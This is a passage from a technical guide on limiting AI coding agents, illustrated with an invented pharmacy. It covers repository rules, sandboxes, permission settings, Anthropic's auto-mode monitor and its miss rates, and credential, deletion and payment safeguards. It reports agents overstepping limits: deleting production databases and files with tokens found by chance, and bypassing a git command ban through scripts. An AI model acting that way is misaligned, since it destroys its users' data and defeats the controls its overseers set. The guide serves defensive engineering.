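| Agent instructions | `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` | Later agents read them |
| Repository controls | `CODEOWNERS` and everything in `.github/` | They decide who reviews code and what runs automatically |
| Scripts that run on developers' machines | `.githooks/`, `.husky/` | They can start when a developer makes a commit |
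| Common documentation | `README.md`, `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `SECURITY.md` | Agents often load them as background |
| Hidden folders | Any top-level folder whose name starts with a dot | They often hold settings for tools and agents |

The team's policy determines what happens next. Under the default, "blocked", the request fails with an error that names the files. Under "fallback-to-issue", the job opens an issue, a written task for the team, with instructions for a person to inspect the changes and apply or reject them. The third policy, "allowed", removes the restriction. A team can also exempt individual files, for example to let an agent update the list of recent changes.

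If the job reads the policy from a variable and doesn't recognise the value, it treats the policy as "blocked". A spelling mistake in the value therefore stops the agent, while a mistake in a code-owner file can leave critical code without an owner.

The default list protects most control files because their names are the same everywhere. It can't protect the invented pharmacy's dose limits, since GitHub doesn't know that `limits.json` could kill someone. The pharmacy can instead list the only files an agent may change:

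```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 3
    allowed-files:
      - product-pages/**
```

With this configuration, an agent can open up to three pull requests per run, and the job rejects any patch that changes a file outside the product pages folder. The protected-file check still runs separately. A list of allowed files is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a new critical folder is off limits as soon as someone creates it.

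The separation does not guarantee that a person will see the change. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that a configured job may publish content or merge pull requests automatically. It lists an experimental output for merging and another for approving a workflow run that is waiting for permission. The merging output could suit the pharmacy's ordinary components. The pharmacy should leave the approval output off, because it would let an agent carry out the approval step meant to protect the repository from agents.

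### The SLSA source levels

A company can also use SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open standard, to show others how well it controls its code. The first versions of SLSA focused on how software is built. The current version, 1.2, was released in November 2025 and added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage code (SLSA, 2025). The track has four levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

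| Source level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation keeps its code in a version control system, such as Git |
| 2 | The code host preserves the branch's history and records who made each change, when, and under which rules |
| 3 | The code host continuously enforces the organisation's own technical rules and records evidence of this |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

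The third level requires an unbroken record of enforcement. If an administrator at the invented pharmacy turns off the required tests for ten minutes and a change merges in that time, the pharmacy has to start a new record from a later version of the code.

The track requires two-person review only at its fourth level. The requirement applies to the final version of the code, so two people also have to agree to any edits made during review. While drafting the track, SLSA (2025) acknowledged that requiring two-person review was controversial among its contributors, who had put it off before.

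SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change meets the requirement if one trusted person uploads it and another reviews it, or if two trusted people review it. An agent is not a trusted person, so on a plain reading a change that an agent uploads needs two human reviewers. Requiring one approval on GitHub would be enough for a developer's change but not for an agent's.

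SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot", a program that can merge changes without review by two people. Its examples include Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating outside packages. But SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent seems a poor fit for this exception because one developer's request or one stranger's bug report can change what it writes.

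Companies can add their own rules from the third level up. Examples in SLSA's *Source* include requiring approval from an expert in every part of the code that a change affects, and cancelling all approvals after every edit. The pharmacy's rules for high-level files come close to both.

Another suggestion is squash merging, which combines each pull request into a single commit when it is merged. This keeps unreviewed intermediate versions out of the main branch's history. However, if the branch requires signed commits, only the pull request's author can squash and merge it on GitHub's website. When the author is an agent, the team would have to do the merge on its own computers or give up either squash merging or required signatures.

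### One repository or two

The invented pharmacy could also move its critical code to a separate repository. Several of the settings above apply to a whole repository or branch, which makes them awkward to use when critical and ordinary code are kept together. For example, to reach the fourth SLSA level for the dose-limit check, the pharmacy would need two people to review every change to the shared main branch. Even if each reviewer spent only five minutes on a change, the 180 ordinary changes would add 30 hours of review a week.

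| | Path rules in one repository | Separate repository for critical code |
|---|---|---|
| Who has write permission | Everyone who works on any of the code | Only people who work on critical code |
| A new critical file | May match no pattern, and then has no protection | Gets the repository's strict rules at once |
| Copilot cloud agent | Available for all the code or none of it | An administrator can turn it off for the critical repository alone |
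| Workflows that run without approval | The riskiest workflow decides for everyone | The ordinary repository can allow them |
| A change to both kinds of code | One pull request, with one set of tests | Two pull requests, in the right order |

The main argument for a single repository is that it makes changes across components easier. If the payment component needs a new field from the product pages, a developer can change and test both together. With two repositories, she has to merge and release the payment change before updating the product pages, and the software may fail if she gets the order wrong. Changes split across repositories are also harder for agents, particularly if they can read only one of the repositories.

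With a separate repository, the ordinary code also needs a file that records which version of the critical module it uses. Anyone who can edit that file could switch the code back to an old version with a known fault, so the pharmacy would have to protect the file as strictly as the module.

The team can estimate how much extra work moving each critical component would create by counting how many of its past changes also touched ordinary code. Suppose that at the invented pharmacy, 2 of the last 50 changes to the dose-limit check and the critical number module also touched ordinary code, compared with 20 of the last 50 changes to payment. Moving the first two would create little extra work, and they are also the components that could cause an overdose. Payment is better left where it is, under path rules, unless the pharmacy can first make it less dependent on the product pages.

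## Setting the limits where the agent runs

GitHub's rules take effect when an agent pushes code or when someone tries to merge it. Before that, the agent works on a computer where it reads files, runs commands and connects to other machines. It could wipe a developer's unsaved work or send a password to a stranger without pushing anything, so the invented pharmacy also needs limits on the machine where the agent runs.

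### Instructions and enforced rules

A line in the agent's instruction file is only a request, because the host program, which connects the model to its tools, adds the line to the text the model reads but does not enforce it. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) reports that agents sometimes break such an instruction, apologise, and break it again soon after.

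An enforced rule is a check in ordinary software that blocks an action whatever the model has written. Christodorescu and colleagues compare enforced rules with instructions to a model, using the example of the no-execute bit, a processor feature that stops a computer from running stored data as a program. Engineers can build other defences on this feature because it works every time, whereas a model may not always follow an instruction.

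Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover things that no file permission can, such as "ask the pharmacist if the unit of a dose is unclear". But the pharmacy shouldn't count them as protection for a critical component.

Few developers seem even to instruct their agents to protect critical code. For *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues used two language models to sort 40,079 agent configuration files from 8,893 public GitHub repositories, and checked samples of the results by hand. About 15% of the files mentioned privacy or security. The researchers read 95 of these closely and found that 26% told the agent to take extra care with security-critical code, such as login or encryption, or to put security findings first. If those 95 are typical, about 4% of all the files contain such an instruction. The true share could be somewhat higher, because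 the researchers were looking for ethical principles of all kinds and might have counted a line such as "leave the payment folder alone" under another heading.

Enforced rules were rarer still. Permission settings, hooks (small programs that run automatically at set points, such as before a command) and connections to outside tools made up only 1.4% of the files in which the study found any ethical principle. One settings file blocked a Git command for discarding changes because the command had destroyed people's work several times. Gao and colleagues may have undercounted these rules, since a hook can block a command without a sentence explaining why. They did not test whether agents obey the written instructions.

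### The host program and the operating system

A model can open a file only by writing a request, which the host program carries out through the operating system. A team can enforce a rule in either the host program or the operating system.

The host program can identify the tool the agent is requesting and stop to ask the user, but it has to assess an action from the request alone. If the invented pharmacy bars the agent's editing tool from the payment folder, the agent could write a short script that makes the same edit, then ask to run it. Vyskočil and colleagues mention reports of agents that bypassed a ban on the `git` command by running Git from a Python script. An agent may do this simply to finish its task, and no list of forbidden commands can cover every such workaround.

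The operating system can block an edit however the agent attempts it, because every program must go through the system to open a file. However, the operating system has no information about the agent's task, so it can lock the payment folder but can't allow only the edits that fix a refund bug.

### The layers of Terok

Vyskočil and colleagues want agents to work for long periods without asking permission. They argue that having to approve every command would remove most of the benefit, and that most developers would eventually click "allow all". Their open-source system, Terok, therefore lets the agent act freely inside a closed environment and controls what enters and leaves it.

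The first layer is a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Terok starts a separate container for each task. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package can damage the container but should not reach the developer's own files. The container shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could still let the package out. Terok therefore also offers a small virtual machine with its own kernel, as an experimental option. The designers first thought isolation alone would be enough, but soon found they needed three more layers.

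One limit is a firewall that blocks outgoing connections by default. Each task has its own list of permitted addresses. When the agent tries to connect to a new address, the developer gets a notification and can allow or refuse the connection.

Another layer keeps credentials out of the container. The hardest case is the key that model usage is billed to, because the agent's host program needs it for every request, but a hijacked agent could send it to a stranger. Terok stores the key outside the container, where a relay program adds it to each request. This hides the key from the agent, but the agent can still use it for any request the relay will pass on. The pharmacy should therefore store only keys with narrow permissions this way, and no keys for its live systems.

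The last layer is a stand-in repository, a local copy that the agent pushes its work to and treats as the real one. A person then inspects the result and chooses which commits or files to forward. The person reads the finished work once instead of every small step, although Vyskočil and colleagues admit that a covert change would be hard to spot.

A team can add read-only mounts to this design. A mount makes an outside folder appear inside the container, and if it is read-only, the kernel blocks any change to the files in it. At the invented pharmacy, an agent rewording product pages can write to the product-page folder but only read the others. The agent could still commit a change to a protected file, because Git can record a new version of a file without changing the copy in the folder. So a program at the stand-in repository rejects any branch with changes outside the permitted folders.

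Vyskočil and colleagues list 12 combinations of a risk and the safeguards that should counter it. They also list two risks that Terok cannot address: dependence on the model's provider and programmers losing their skills. They assume that the container holds and that the computer underneath is sound. Their argument is reasonable, but they report no experiment and do not measure how often the layers would stop a real attack.

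### Binding a rule to the file

A rule that protects a folder can fail because a file in it may have more than one name. Suppose a developer at the invented pharmacy puts a link to the dose-limit file in the product pages folder so that the pages can display the limits. If the rule protects only names that begin with `/dose-limit-check/`, an agent that edits the file through the link will pass the check and change the real dose limits. The file that a name refers to can also change between the check and the edit.

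*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) therefore proposes that a system should decide whether to allow a request based on the file itself. In the paper's prototype for Mac computers, the agent runs in a sandbox and has to send every request to a separate program called a broker. The broker works out which file the request would reach, applies the rules to that file, and checks that it is still the same file when opening it. The same rules restrict any program the broker starts for the agent. If a person approves an action, the approval works once and only for the file the person was shown.

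Commey tested the prototype and four simpler arrangements with 74 scripted attacks, assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent completely.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks out of 74 |
|---|---|
| No limits | 74 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around the commands | 56 |
| Broker, without a sandbox around the agent | 12 |
| Broker, with a sandbox around the agent | 2 |

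The full prototype blocked 58 attacks and held another 14 for a person to decide. Removing the sandbox around the agent let in all ten attacks that avoided the broker, so a careful check is of little use if the agent can bypass it. The two attacks that got past the full prototype both sent a secret to an address that the rules allowed. A firewall limits where data can go but is much worse at detecting what the data contains, which is another reason to keep secrets out of the container.

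These results probably overstate how well the prototype works, because Commey designed both the defence and the attacks. The third arrangement imitates the sandboxes in existing products, so its score does not measure any particular one. Commey also reports eight flaws he found in his own system during the work, seven of them mismatches between a name and what it referred to. Ordinary permission rules probably contain such mismatches too, since he kept making them even in a system designed around this problem.

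The protection also interfered with some legitimate work. The prototype completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows.

### Five classes of agent

A team that runs many agents needs a simple way to decide which limits each one gets. Madatha sorts agents into five permission classes in his deterministic control plane, a layer of ordinary software that checks an agent's definition before a developer can install the agent. "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same answer, which is not true of a language model.

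| Class | Intended work | File access | Can run commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Exploring and reviewing code | Read and search | No |
| Scribe | Documentation and similar writing | Read, and write in declared folders | No |
| Operations | Git, testing and releases | Read and write | Yes |
| Specialist | Writing and analysing code | Read and write | Yes |
| Orchestrator | Directing other agents | Unrestricted | Yes |

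If someone gives a read-only agent a tool for running commands, the installation fails. The control plane also has a list of dangerous commands and file locations that applies to all five classes.

At the invented pharmacy, an agent that rewords product pages could be a scribe, confined to one folder. It could not run the tests, so the deployment pipeline would have to run them. An agent that fixes payment code would be a specialist. Madatha's program checks which folder an agent writes to only if the agent is a scribe, so the payment specialist could also edit the dose limits. The class determines which tools the specialist has, but the pharmacy would still need the container to limit which folders it can change.

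To test whether the checks block violations, Madatha altered 10 files after the system had recorded their contents, gave 15 agents tools that their class forbids, and wrote 20 commands and file paths that matched the forbidden list. The system caught all 45 violations. He stresses that these tests show only that each check detects the violation it was built for, and do not measure the system's effect on real projects.

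### Permission settings in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. According to its documentation, a "deny" rule blocks a tool, an "ask" rule makes the program ask for confirmation, and an "allow" rule lets the agent use the tool without confirmation. Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, so a broad "allow" can never cancel a "deny", wherever it appears in the file. This is safer than GitHub's code-owner file, where a careless last line overrides the ones above it.

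When no rule matches, Claude Code normally asks before it edits a file or runs a command. If the user tells it not to ask again, permission to edit lasts until the session ends, but permission to run a command is permanent for that command in that project, even if the user gave it in a hurry.

A user can also turn off permission prompts with the `bypassPermissions` mode. Anthropic warns that this mode skips even the prompts for protected paths such as `.git`, which holds Git's records, and `.claude`, which holds the agent's own settings. It advises using the mode only in an isolated container or virtual machine. An organisation can disable the mode, and should do so in managed settings, which it can deliver centrally and a developer cannot override.

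Cursor and OpenAI's Codex treat a project's own files differently, according to Madatha's comparison of June 2026. Cursor applies its written rules to files that match a pattern, and it can run a hook before each command. Madatha's system uses that hook to screen commands, and Cursor blocks the command if the screening program fails. Codex reads `AGENTS.md` but does not enforce permissions written there, so a team has to set its limits through Codex's own permission modes, which include Auto-review and Full Access. Madatha cautions that these formats change quickly.

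### The pharmacy's rules

The invented pharmacy puts these rules in Claude Code's managed settings:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(**/.github/**)",
      "Edit(**/.claude/**)",
      "Edit(**/AGENTS.md)",
      "Edit(**/CLAUDE.md)",
      "Read(**/.env)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Edit(**/dose-limit-check/**)",
      "Edit(**/number-library/critical/**)",
      "Edit(**/payment/**)",
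      "Edit(**/order-database/**)",
      "Edit(**/login/**)",
      "Edit(**/session-store/**)"
    ],
    "allow": [
      "Edit(**/product-pages/**)",
      "Bash(npm run test *)"
    ],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  }
}
```

The "deny" rules make control files read-only and hide `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords. Agents may propose changes to high-level components, so those folders are under "ask", and a developer has to confirm that the task really involves them. The last "allow" rule lets the agent run tests. Those tests may include code that the agent has just written, which could change files in any folder without using the editing tool. The pharmacy therefore also limits the container for each task:

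| Limit at the invented pharmacy | Rewording product pages | Changing the dose-limit check |
|---|---|---|
| Folders the agent can change | Product pages | Dose-limit check, except its tests |
| Rest of the repository | Read-only | Read-only |
| Network | The model's provider and a store of checked packages | The same |
| Credentials in the container | None | None |
| What the stand-in repository passes on | Branches that change only product pages | Branches that change only the dose-limit check, without its tests |

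The developer picks the task type from a fixed list before the agent starts, so text the agent reads later cannot widen the limits. The dose tests are read-only here because the pharmacy requires a separate pull request for changes to them. Branches that leave the stand-in repository must still meet GitHub's approval rules.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new ability needs configuring and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. The pharmacy can reuse one setup for many ordinary tasks, but a payment change that needs an unusual tool may have to wait until an engineer adjusts the container.

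### Asking a person or a model

Some actions within the enforced limits could still do harm, such as deleting a branch that holds a colleague's unfinished work. The usual safeguard is to ask the user to approve each one. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, it reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, but the prompts can mislead the people who read them.

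Auto mode replaces most of the questions with a second model, which judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user asked for it. It works in several steps:

1. Claude Code lets through tools that only read or search, along with edits to files inside the project.
2. For other actions, such as running a command, the second model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking.
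3. If the quick decision is to block, the model reasons through the case and decides again.
4. After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, bring the user back in.

Vyskočil and colleagues object to using one model to guard another because an attacker who can trick one agent might trick both. Anthropic's design partly answers this objection. The guarding model sees the user's messages and the actions the agent requests, but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so an instruction hidden in a page does not reach it directly. It doesn't see the agent's explanations either, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to reverse a refusal.

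In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that its user had not authorised, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The quick decision alone would have missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions.

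In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, an agent asked to clean up a pull request might overwrite the branch's history, even though the user never mentioned doing so.

Suppose the invented pharmacy's agents take 10,000 actions a week and five of them are dangerous. At Anthropic's error rates, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and let roughly one dangerous action through. Auto mode alone would therefore be a poor safeguard for the order database.

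A person reviewing an agent's commands may catch far fewer dangerous ones than auto mode does. For its August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

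Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a pharmacy engineer would. But the gap is so wide that more realistic conditions would probably narrow it without reversing it. The study's comparison is with people who click through a long series of prompts, so it provides little evidence about an engineer who gets one question a day about the dose limits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

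Auto mode allows edits inside the project without checking them, so it would not flag a new number in the dose-limit file. Anthropic reasons that people can review such edits later through version control. The pharmacy's "ask" rules still apply in auto mode, so a developer would have to confirm the first edit to the folder containing that file.

The pharmacy therefore uses auto mode for routine commands inside the container and asks people few questions. It may also get better answers by asking about a whole task. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Some users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they are evidently reading the plans. For any task on a high-level component, the pharmacy has the agent write a plan that names the files it will change, and a developer approves the plan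 before the container makes those files writable.

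## Protecting live systems, data and money

GitHub's rules and the container both control changes that begin as edits to files, but an agent with a credential for a live system can delete a database or pay a refund without editing a file. The invented pharmacy gives its agents no access to the live systems behind its high-level components, but an agent may find a credential that nobody meant it to have. This happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car-rental businesses.

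### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, events went as follows:

1. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
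2. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database's files.
3. To do this it needed a Railway token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses.
4. The agent used the token to send one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway deleted the live database's volume at once, without asking for confirmation.
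5. The backups on the same volume disappeared too. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

He wrote all this before he knew whether the data would come back. Railway has since recovered the database, and PocketOS has all its data again, according to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site even for customers who never set up backups. Its chief executive said his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (6abc, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). That half-hour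 excludes the wait before they connected. Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, so PocketOS probably lost little data for good but went without its recent records for more than a day.

Railway may not restore other customers' data. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, its support bot told the user shkumbin that the company does not restore data after deletions that users start themselves.

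Crane also published the agent's written explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be cautious about details from the chatbot. When asked why it did something, a model writes a plausible answer that may have little to do with what produced the action. The request and the token's permissions are much better evidence, and are enough to work out which controls were missing.

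### The AWS Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud bills, stopped working in one AWS region. Two months later, the Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, resolve a problem without intervention. Kiro decided to delete the environment and recreate it, and the outage lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary (2026), AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and those engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required. The newspaper also reported a second, similar outage.

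Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that someone takes on to do a job). It said no customer had contacted it about the interruption and the claim of a second outage was entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon then added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

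The two accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. In its statement, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times' version also involves an agent with too much access. Amazon is right that a person using the same role could have made the same mistake. That is a good reason to fix the role, but it doesn't show that the agent's judgement was sound.

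The table matches each failure with a control that would probably have prevented or limited it. The last row comes from the Amazon retail outages.

| What went wrong | Where | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A token meant for web addresses could delete a database | PocketOS | Short-lived credentials limited to one environment and action |
| An agent working in staging could reach the live system | PocketOS | A separate account for the live system |
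| The deletion took effect at once | PocketOS | Delayed deletion |
| The backups disappeared with the data | PocketOS | Backups the agent cannot delete |
| One engineer's role was enough to make a drastic change | AWS Kiro | A narrower role, and a second person for destructive actions |
| A release without approval cut US orders by 99% | Amazon retail | Staged release with automatic rollback |

### Limiting what a credential can do

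A company can run a service that issues a new credential for each task. The credential specifies an environment, a list of permitted actions and an expiry time, and the live system checks all three on every request. Suppose an engineer at the example pharmacy has to correct 300 delivery addresses. She gets a credential that can change addresses in the live order database for 15 minutes. If she or an agent on her laptop uses it to try to delete a table, the database rejects the request. An agent that finds the credential in a file the next day can't use it, because it has expired.

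The actions a token allows matter more than its expiry time, because an agent that finds an unexpired token needs only seconds to use it. At PocketOS, a token that could change only web addresses could not have deleted a volume.

Crane complained that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's tokens can cover a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and environment. Limiting where a token works may not have been enough here. If PocketOS had needed the token for its live web addresses, even a token restricted to the live environment might have been able to delete the live volume. Railway also offers permissions for individual actions, but designed them for outside apps that act for a user.

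Narrow credentials take work to set up. A token can also expire during a long repair, stopping it halfway and leaving some records changed and others not. The service that issues the tokens becomes a critical component too, since engineers cannot repair anything while it is down.

A separate account for the live system gives some protection when someone gets these details wrong. The pharmacy can keep its staging environment in one cloud account and its live servers in another, with different logins. Even a broad credential for the staging account then gives no access to the live one. This works only if nobody leaves a credential for the live account on a machine where agents work. The pharmacy also has to maintain two sets of servers and settings, and if they come to differ, a change that worked in staging may fail on the live system.

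### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, a request to delete something only disconnects it and starts a timer. The provider erases the data when the timer runs out, and the owner can cancel until then. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to cancel if they deleted a volume through its website, but deletion through the API was immediate. Another customer had lost a volume this way on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee explained that the deletion was permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the website. Agents are much more likely to use the API, so the delay didn't cover the deletions they were most likely to make.

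Railway extended the delay to volume deletions through the API and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that all deletes now wait 48 hours. But after a customer accidentally deleted a whole project from the command line in June, support staff still described command-line and API deletions as immediate and permanent, in a reply quoted in whoszsubham's *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (2026). The delay may not have covered whole projects, or the reply may have been out of date. A team that relies on such a delay should test it on harmless examples of each kind of object, using each method of deletion.

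A deletion delay also helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes a volume at the invented pharmacy at 6 p.m. on a Friday and staff return at 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, a 48-hour delay has already run out. The pharmacy needs a longer delay, or an alarm that reaches an engineer whenever anything on the live system is due for deletion. The agent's credential must not let it shorten the delay.

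Keeping deleted data temporarily can block or confuse users. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not reinstall a service because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, repeated a deletion several times because the success message didn't mention that Railway would keep the volume for 48 hours. An agent could easily make the same mistake and look for a more forceful command.

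The delay applies to deleting the volume, but not to changes made inside it. A single database command can delete every table while leaving the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings and financial records this way. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how Prisma, which makes software for working with databases, responded by removing the database reset command from its tool. This prevents some accidents, but an agent that has the database password can still send the deletion command itself.

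### Backups the agent cannot delete

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot reach it. Companies usually keep the copies in a different account, where the live system can add new copies but cannot change or delete old ones. The storage provider can also lock each copy for a fixed period, such as 30 days, during which even an administrator cannot delete it. The company must then pay to store every copy for the whole period, and cannot erase one early even if it contains data the company should not have kept.

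The invented pharmacy's nightly backup already meets the main condition, since the database's own credential cannot delete it. But if an agent wipes the database just before midnight, the last copy lacks nearly a day's orders. The pharmacy can avoid most of this loss by recording every change as it happens and storing the record with the backups. It can then restore the last copy and replay the changes up to the moment before the damage. In Railway's guide to this method, the data is restored to a new service with its own empty volume. The damaged database stays as it was, so engineers can still copy out any good orders that arrived after the mistake.

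A later, smaller case shows the benefit of a second copy. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He recovered them from Dropbox, an online storage service. These were one person's files and not a live system, but Baude reported the incident himself and there is no dispute that Claude deleted them.

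That autumn, the producers of a Swedish television series lost a finished season, and their backup failed. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors, while newspaper sources blamed an AI agent, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The editors had to start again from the raw footage, and the premiere moved from November to some time in 2027.

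### A second person for destructive actions

A destructive action deletes or overwrites something and is hard to undo. The invented pharmacy can require two people for each one. An engineer submits the exact command, and the system calculates how many records it would affect. A colleague reviews both, and if she approves on her own device, a separate program runs only that command. If a repair meant for 300 orders would change 300,000, she should notice the difference and reject it.

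Crane wants every provider to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, and suggests having the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or e-mail. These options vary in strength, since an agent can type a name as easily as a person can and could read an e-mailed code if it has access to its user's e-mail. A prompt on a colleague's phone is harder for an agent to get past.

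Amazon's new rule could require a colleague to approve either an engineer's access to the live system or each destructive command. Under the first reading, the engineer's agent may run any command during the approved session. Under the second, the colleague has a chance to stop a plan to delete the whole environment. Amazon has not explained publicly which it requires. As The Stack points out, it also did not specify who counts as a "peer", whereas at the pharmacy only a person counts as one.

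The main drawback of requiring a colleague's approval is delay. A command that runs in a second may have to wait 20 minutes if the colleague is in a meeting. At 3 a.m. there may be no colleague available, so the pharmacy also needs a form of emergency access. The pharmacy should keep the list of destructive actions short to avoid approval fatigue.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

A staged release gives a new version to a few customers first, and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring software compares error rates and similar figures between the old and new versions, and automatically puts everyone back on the old version if the new one does worse by more than a set amount.

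Suppose the invented pharmacy takes 400 orders an hour, and a new version of the payment component charges one customer in ten twice. If everyone gets it at once and staff need an hour to notice, about 40 customers pay double. If the pharmacy starts with 1% of orders for an hour, four orders go through the new version, with about a 34% chance that at least one is charged twice. The next stage, at 10%, covers 40 orders and raises that chance to about 99%. If the software reacts at the end of that second hour, between four and five customers have paid double on average.

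The method works badly for faults that rarely show up. The dose-limit check stops perhaps one order in 2,000, or about one every five hours at this rate. At the 10% stage, the new version would receive an order it should stop only about once every 50 hours. The pharmacy can instead run both versions on every order, let only the old one decide, and have a pharmacist review each disagreement before switching to the new one.

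Even a large company can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft's e-mail and Teams services failed for more than 24 hours in November 2026 because of a defect it had introduced in July. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) explains that the defect had no visible effect until traffic rose while about 14% of server capacity was out of use. It would therefore not have triggered an automatic rollback in July. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved.

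Releasing several changes together makes a rollback harder, because nobody knows which change to undo. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that US senator Mark Warner linked that month's run of outages to organisations rushing to fix flaws found by AI, sometimes with several updates at once. Microsoft found a four-month-old defect, which fits poorly with his explanation, but the risk he describes is real for a team whose agents produce 200 changes a week.

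Staged release also slows urgent repairs, and the old and new versions must be able to read the same data while both are running. Customers who were charged twice still need refunds after a rollback.

### Money

An agent's payment can become final before anyone has looked at it, and the bank may refuse to reverse it. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under US rules for transfers from consumers' accounts, a payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent then did something she never intended. A business is usually bound by a payment order if its bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith.

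Limits on an agent's payments have to apply before the money leaves, because good records help settle who was responsible but do not prevent the loss. Google has designed a payment protocol for agents that records what each party saw. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this is no help when the agent buys something its user didn't approve.

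Suppose the invented pharmacy opens a shop for American customers and lets an agent request refunds there. The agent has no credential for the payment component. It sends each request to a small refund program, which follows fixed rules:

- No refund is larger than 50 dollars.
- Refunds add up to no more than 1,000 dollars in any 24 hours.
- A person checks the list every 24 hours and can switch the agent off.

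The pharmacy can lose at most 1,000 dollars before the check, or 20 refunds of 50 dollars. Without the daily limit, a hijacked agent that requested one refund a second could take 4.32 million dollars in the same time without exceeding the 50-dollar limit on any refund.

The limit applies to any 24 hours because one that reset at midnight would allow a larger loss. If the person checked at noon, the agent could pay out 1,000 dollars just before midnight and another 1,000 just after, for a loss of 2,000 dollars before the next check. The check also has to happen every day. If nobody looks between Friday morning and Monday morning, the pharmacy could lose 3,000 dollars. And if the person checks on time but mistakes the false refunds for real ones, the pharmacy goes on losing up to 1,000 dollars a day.

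The program has to add each refund to the total before it pays. Otherwise, if the total is 950 dollars, two requests that arrive together could both pass and bring it to 1,050. The limits are in a control file that agents cannot change.

The limits delay some honest customers. Anyone owed 60 dollars has to wait for a person, and so does everyone else once the daily limit is used up. An attacker could use up the daily limit on purpose to cause this delay.

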